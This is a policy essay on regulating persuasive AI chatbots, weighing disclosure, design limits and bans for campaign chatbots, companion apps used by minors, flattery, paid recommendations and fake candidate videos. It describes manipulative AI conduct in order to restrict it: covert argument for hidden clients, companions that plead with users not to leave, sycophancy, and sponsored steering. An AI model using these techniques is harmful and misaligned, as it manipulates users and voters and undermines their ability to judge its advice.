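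Restrictions for minors can also affect adults, because a company has to know who is a minor. California lets companies either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Under the KIDS Act, chatbots would have to follow the rules for minors unless the company had established that the user was over 18 (Galissaire, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, 2026). An adult who didn't want to prove their age would get the child's version, with no long-term memory by default and less simulated affection.

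When a phone or computer can't supply the user's age, California's planned standard would accept a face scan, an identity document or a cryptographic check, but not the user's own statement of their age. New York requires companies to offer a method that doesn't need government identification and to delete the data afterwards. These checks burden adults less than the Massachusetts tobacco rule does, because an adult can remove the restriction in a minute or two, though some people will still object to showing their face to a company before telling it their problems.

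A company can also avoid most of California's law by excluding children. It must then check users' ages and publish how it does so, but it needs no child safety policy or audit. This is likely the cheapest choice for a small developer. If enough companies do this, California's children could lose access to many chatbots, including useful ones, which Newsom said he wanted to prevent when he vetoed AB 1064.

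## Which persuasive uses of AI call for more than disclosure?

Current laws sort persuasive AI mainly by the user's age. The earlier bans are a reason to consider the kind of persuasion as well, since American broadcasters barred hidden messages for both adults and children. On that approach, a campaign chatbot that is open about its purpose needs only a good disclosure. A chatbot that hides whom it works for, or slips paid recommendations into its advice, calls for restriction even if all its users are adults. Companion apps for minors and fabricated videos of candidates are mixed cases, where a narrow ban makes sense but a broad one would go too far.

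The table applies the eight conditions from the earlier bans. Several entries are judgements on thin evidence.

| Condition | Open campaign chatbot | Hidden client | Companion app, minors | Flattery, adults | Paid advice, adults | Fake candidate video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | None shown | None shown | In some cases | In rare cases | Mostly no | Possibly, near an election |
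| Addiction or loss of control | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Audience cannot use the information | No | Yes, while hidden | Largely | Largely | Largely | Partly |
| Concealment built in | No | Yes | No | No | Often | Yes, without a label |
| Harm to others | Election results | Election results | Slight | Some | Slight | Candidate and voters |
| Milder measures tried and found wanting | No | No | Notices, never trialled | Warnings, in an experiment | Labels, in an experiment | Labels, partly |
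| Little legitimate value lost | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes, except satire |
| Enforceable definition | Yes | Mostly | For some features | No | Mostly | Mostly |

### A campaign chatbot that is open about its purpose

Suppose a political party offers adults a chatbot, under the party's own name, that argues for its candidate. This meets two conditions for a ban but not the others: a law could easily define such a chatbot, and the election result affects people who never talked to it. Adults can use a disclosure if it reveals the chatbot's aim and not just that it is an AI. Even with that disclosure, the chatbot would probably keep about four-fifths of its persuasive effect in an ordinary app, where many users skim past notices.

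The effect that remains after disclosure matters more when more people use the chatbot. If one voter in ten talked to a chatbot as persuasive as the pro-Harris one (3.9 points), and four-fifths of the effect remained, average support across all voters would shift by 0.31 points (0.1 × 0.8 × 3.9). If 1.7% of voters talked to it, matching the reply rate one American campaign got in 2026, the shift would be 0.05 points. Opponents can run chatbots too, which would cancel some of the shift.

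A prohibition would deprive adults of arguments they had asked to hear, and the officials enforcing it would have elections of their own to win. A cap on speed and length would be milder but would also hamper honest corrections. Disclosure is therefore enough for now, if it names the sponsor and the aim and an auditor can check it against the chatbot's instructions. This conclusion rests on few experiments, and nobody seems to have tested a disclosure of persuasive intent on a choice between candidates or on people who see it every week. The conclusion could also change if campaigns began to reach voters through an assistant those voters already use every day.

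### A chatbot that hides whom it argues for

The closest precedent for prohibiting covert AI persuasion is subliminal advertising. Users can't weigh a motive they don't know about, and under a ban persuaders could still make every argument openly. The case for prohibition doesn't rest on severe harm, since eight weeks of covert argument barely changed users' views.

Goutbeek explains that the harm threshold in the EU's AI Act works poorly for politics. If a chatbot talks someone into voting for another party, that person hasn't suffered an injury a regulator could identify. The danger is that a few companies gain the power to steer millions of people.

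When a chatbot secretly argues for a client, requiring disclosure has nearly the same effect as forbidding concealment, because the concealment ends once the chatbot names the client. But people running a covert campaign won't follow a labelling rule, so the law needs to penalise the client as well as give the chatbot's maker a duty to disclose. A workable offence would be to pay for an AI system to argue for someone, or instruct it to, while hiding this from the user. Contracts and written instructions could prove the offence, but a slant that a company had trained into its own model would be harder to prove, because there might be no written order.

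The ban would have some drawbacks. People who fear reprisals have good reasons to write about politics anonymously, so the ban should cover automated conversations but not a person who uses AI to polish an unsigned leaflet. Researchers would need an exemption, since the eight-week experiment relied on concealment. With those limits, a prohibition is justified for adults as well as minors. Nobody knows how common the practice is, but that matters less here than it would for other bans because this one would restrict honest persuaders so little.

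### A companion app that builds dependence in minors

Families have sued chatbot companies after suicides. Goutbeek counts at least seven suicide-related lawsuits against OpenAI after the one over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. These lawsuits show that grave harm is possible, but not how often companion features cause it.

The evidence on dependence is more systematic. Goutbeek reports a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which an AI designed to build a relationship increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use felt no better but wanted to use AI more. Ambrose objects that "addiction" is not an accurate scientific term for chatbot use, and wanting something more is indeed different from being unable to stop.

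Some apps are designed to keep people from leaving. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, gives the example of an AI companion that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" A notice that the companion is software does little to counter this, because a teenager can know that and still feel guilty.

A ban on AI companions would also remove benefits. According to ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), 72% of young people in one survey had tried an AI companion. Most saw it as a tool rather than a friend, though many used it for advice, emotional support or practice at social skills. Goutbeek describes an experiment in which a single 15-minute chat reduced loneliness, but argues that the long-run effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. A teenager who would otherwise be scrolling alone may gain from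 it, while one who gives up evenings with friends loses something. Bernstein cites research that linked heavy, long-term use to greater loneliness, though lonely people may also be the heaviest users.

Restricting design fits this evidence best, if the forbidden features are specific. The proposed EU KIDS Act would ban designs likely to create dependency, so companies would have to predict how a child will feel months later. Roeingh gives more concrete warning signs: the companion gets upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. An inspector could test for the first sign by saying goodbye to a chatbot a thousand times and counting the replies that plead with the user to stay. Roeingh also points out that the proposal doesn't expressly cover training, which causes much agreeable behaviour, so inspectors should judge what the chatbot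 does as well as how the company configured it.

The same AI companion may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old very differently. Young children don't yet recognise persuasion in advertisements, so excluding them from companion apps altogether would be a reasonable precaution, although there is little direct evidence on how children that young respond to companions.

### An assistant that flatters adults or carries advertising

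These two kinds of persuasion need different rules, even when one assistant does both. Warnings did little against flattery, but a ban on it for adult users would be hard to write. Ambrose points out that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another sycophantic.

Ambrose also cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice, and takes this as a reason to leave flattery alone. The finding is also a reason to doubt that competition will fix the problem, since a company whose assistant disagrees more often may lose users.

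Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would test chatbots and publish scores, modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that has crash-tested cars since 1997. Cars with five stars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than cars with two. When the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and its maker stopped producing it. Published scores are a form of disclosure that puts pressure on the company, so they can work even if most users never see them. But car buyers don't want to be injured, while many users like being flattered, so a bad score might do a chatbot maker little harm. Parents and employers who choose an assistant for other people may care more. For flattery aimed at adults, the evidence supports published tests at most.

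Paid recommendations are easier to restrict. In the e-book experiment, neutral descriptions reduced steering far more than labels did. A rule could likewise keep advertisements out of the answer while still letting sellers buy space beside it.

Goutbeek recommends such a rule as a fallback if governments won't restrict advertising more broadly. When the paper came out in April 2026, no major company was putting paid content inside a chatbot's answers, and OpenAI's chief executive had promised not to. A ban would have cost the industry almost nothing then, just as giving up subliminal messages cost broadcasters little. But the commercial pressure is growing. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a paper for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) surveyed nine AI companies and judged that seven were confirmed or likely to be showing advertisements in AI chats, using chats to target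 advertisements elsewhere, or both. Google now gets most of its revenue from advertising, although its founders once warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", as Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* recalls.

A regulator could enforce the rule by marking one product as sponsored, then another, asking the assistant the same questions each time, and comparing its descriptions. This test would detect a preference for sponsored products whether it came from training or from written instructions. It would miss brands that pay nobody at the AI company but shape their own web pages so that chatbots recommend them, which Kopp describes as a growing industry. The support for the rule comes mainly from one experiment on cheap books.

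### A fabricated video of a candidate

In the experiments, warnings removed only part of the effect of fake videos. The experiments used invented people and didn't measure votes. If a fake appears on the eve of an election, there may be no time to correct it.

Satire is the main legitimate use that regulation could restrict. Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris didn't need to fool anyone, so a modest label would have done it little harm. For videos not meant as jokes, a narrow ban is reasonable. It would prohibit knowingly presenting a fabricated recording of a candidate as real in order to mislead voters. Such a ban would be closer to a fraud law than to the broad California law that a judge struck down.

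The offence should apply to those who make or commission the video. If platforms had to remove suspected fakes quickly, they would also remove some genuine recordings, and even labelling a genuine recording as fake does harm. A prohibition would deter political parties and consultants, who can be identified, but not an anonymous forger abroad. A quick account of what happened is probably a better defence against such a forger.

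### Five questions for a lawmaker

These cases suggest a short series of questions, which a lawmaker can ask about other persuasive uses too.

1. Can the audience use the information? If young children can't, restrict the persuasion for them. If it doesn't depend on the user's judgement at all, as with a plea not to leave, restrict the technique.
2. Does the disclosure reveal something people don't know? If everyone knows they are talking to an AI, an identity notice adds nothing, and the law should require a more useful fact, such as the chatbot's aim.
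3. Is the residual effect tolerable at the scale of use? This means multiplying what remains by the number of people reached, and then asking how bad the result would be. A shift of 0.3 points in support for a candidate could decide a close election, while a much larger shift towards a sponsored novel does little damage.
4. Can the law define the forbidden act? If not, lawmakers should narrow it until an inspector could check for it, or rely on published tests.
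5. Will the persuasion move to another channel? If so, the rule has to cover that channel too, or lawmakers should expect less from it. A power to update the rule helps. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add new tricks to its blacklist of deceptive designs without a new law, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains.

Cigarette commercials in 1970 are a useful test of these questions. Small children couldn't use a warning, adults had been seeing one on every pack since 1966, and the commercials were still helping to sell a deadly product. Officials could easily define a cigarette commercial, and the advertising money was likely to move to print. These answers would have supported the ban Congress passed. They would also have given Congress reason to address magazine advertising and replace the anti-smoking messages, but it did neither.

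The third question is the hardest because it depends on a judgement about harm. The answer was clear for cigarettes but is much less clear for most chatbots.

### Where the tobacco comparison breaks down

Ambrose disagrees with lawmakers who compare chatbots to tobacco, arguing that no cigarette is safe because every brand contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ from each other. A ban on cigarette advertising loses very little of value, but a ban on persuasive chatbots would also block the ones that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

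Governments can put a value on preventing deaths from smoking, but there is no equivalent figure for preventing harm from a companion app or a flattering assistant.

Bernstein points to loneliness, citing the US Surgeon General's estimate that a lack of social connection harms health about as much as smoking fifteen cigarettes a day. The estimate doesn't measure how much loneliness chatbots cause, and there is little evidence on that. Bernstein also cites a fall in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from roughly 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so chatbots can't have caused much of that fall.

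The law causes some of this ignorance. According to Goutbeek, researchers in the EU who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients must treat it as a medical device, which requires registration and approval, even though the same patients use it freely at home. The paper sensibly proposes that if people may lawfully use a system for their well-being, researchers should be allowed to study that use.

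Some of the tobacco record applies to AI companions. Bernstein argues that a company that drops its companion's most engaging features alone will lose users to rivals, and cigarette companies were in a similar position by 1969. But a cigarette maker can't remove the harm and still sell a cigarette, whereas a chatbot would still be useful without messages designed to keep a child from leaving. Prescription drugs are therefore a better comparison, since they also have both benefits and risks.

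### The argument over bans

Building on the drug comparison, Bernstein would require a company to show before launch that its companion has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. For companions already on the market, Bernstein wants a power of recall. Bernstein argues that proposals to keep minors off these products are recalls, not the paternalistic bans opponents call them, because a company could return with a safer product. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) also supports barring minors. Calling the restriction a recall doesn't do much to answer the charge of paternalism, though, because proving that a chatbot doesn't displace friendships could take years, by which time a 15-year-old would be an adult.

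Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, accepts that chatbots need regulation but opposes banning children from them. *Government Has a Choice* argues that age checks would spread to every service that adds AI, and that children would lose help with learning and accessibility. Geist also expects teenagers to switch to open models on their own laptops, or to foreign services with no safety staff. The use of open models is the best objection to the recall idea, because a downloaded model can't be removed from laptops the way a recalled drug is removed from pharmacies.

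Geist adds that no country has tested such a ban. The nearest evidence is from Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. After three months, about 70% of the under-16s who had been using social media still had access to at least one of the banned platforms. The other 30% or so had lost access to all of them, which is a sizeable effect for three months, though it isn't clear from this figure where they went instead.

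Geist argues that Canada's Charter protects the right to receive information as well as to express it. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children, but that law didn't stop a teenager from asking about an illness. Geist proposes a transparency law, stronger privacy law and an enforceable duty to act responsibly, with different designs for 10-year-olds and 16-year-olds. That duty is a design restriction, so his real dispute with Bernstein is over whether minors should have access at all.

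Ambrose, writing for ITIF, rejects bans, time limits and warning labels. He predicts that users will click through the labels as they do with cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes the same comparison to argue for stricter rules. The Digital Fairness Act would deal with addictive features, including some AI interactions, largely by requiring an off switch. The Commission considered turning the features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among people who told the Commission they wanted action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in.

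Both are right about cookie banners, but the comparison also weakens the case for the parental controls that Ambrose prefers. Kopp reports that only about half of parents know their teenagers use chatbots, and Bernstein adds that children routinely get round such controls. Ambrose also wants chatbots to disclose paid content, but disclosure had little effect in the e-book experiment.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes age verification and design mandates, but in *Digital Fairness in the EU* it asks for an explicit ban on interfaces that distort users' choices. EFF is most critical of the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill to keep minors off AI companions. It warns that a shop might block teenagers from its customer service chatbot because that is cheaper than checking ages. Congress has narrowed the bill, but in *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act,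 But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), EFF still expects small developers to block young users. It prefers enforcement against bad actors together with privacy laws for everyone.

Privacy law would protect people's secrets, but probably wouldn't make chatbots much less persuasive. Kopp argues that AI systems increasingly judge how to influence someone from the current conversation, without keeping a profile. Personal tailoring also added very little persuasive effect in the large British study. Enforcement is difficult because the conversations are private. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that consumer law often already forbade deceptive design, but the tricks spread because regulators had to prove each one unfair. That favours a short list of forbidden acts over a general duty.

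Goutbeek argues that advertising gives AI companies an incentive to increase use. Each question a subscriber asks uses computing power that the company pays for, so its ideal customer gets a lot of value from little use. With advertising, revenue grows with use. Goutbeek would therefore forbid advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, unless the company could show that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy.

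Ambrose replies that advertising pays for free services, which poorer families need most. Goutbeek answers that if AI therapy works, health systems should test and provide it, and if it doesn't, nobody is worse off without free access to it. But hardly any general assistant could qualify for the exemption, so the rule would also remove advertising from the assistant a pupil uses for maths homework. Keeping paid influence out of the answers, instead of removing all advertising, would avoid most of that problem.

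A company that sells subscriptions has as much to gain from users' attachment as one that sells advertising, because attached customers are less likely to cancel. OpenAI brought back its GPT-4o model within days of withdrawing it because attached users protested, months before the company announced any advertising.
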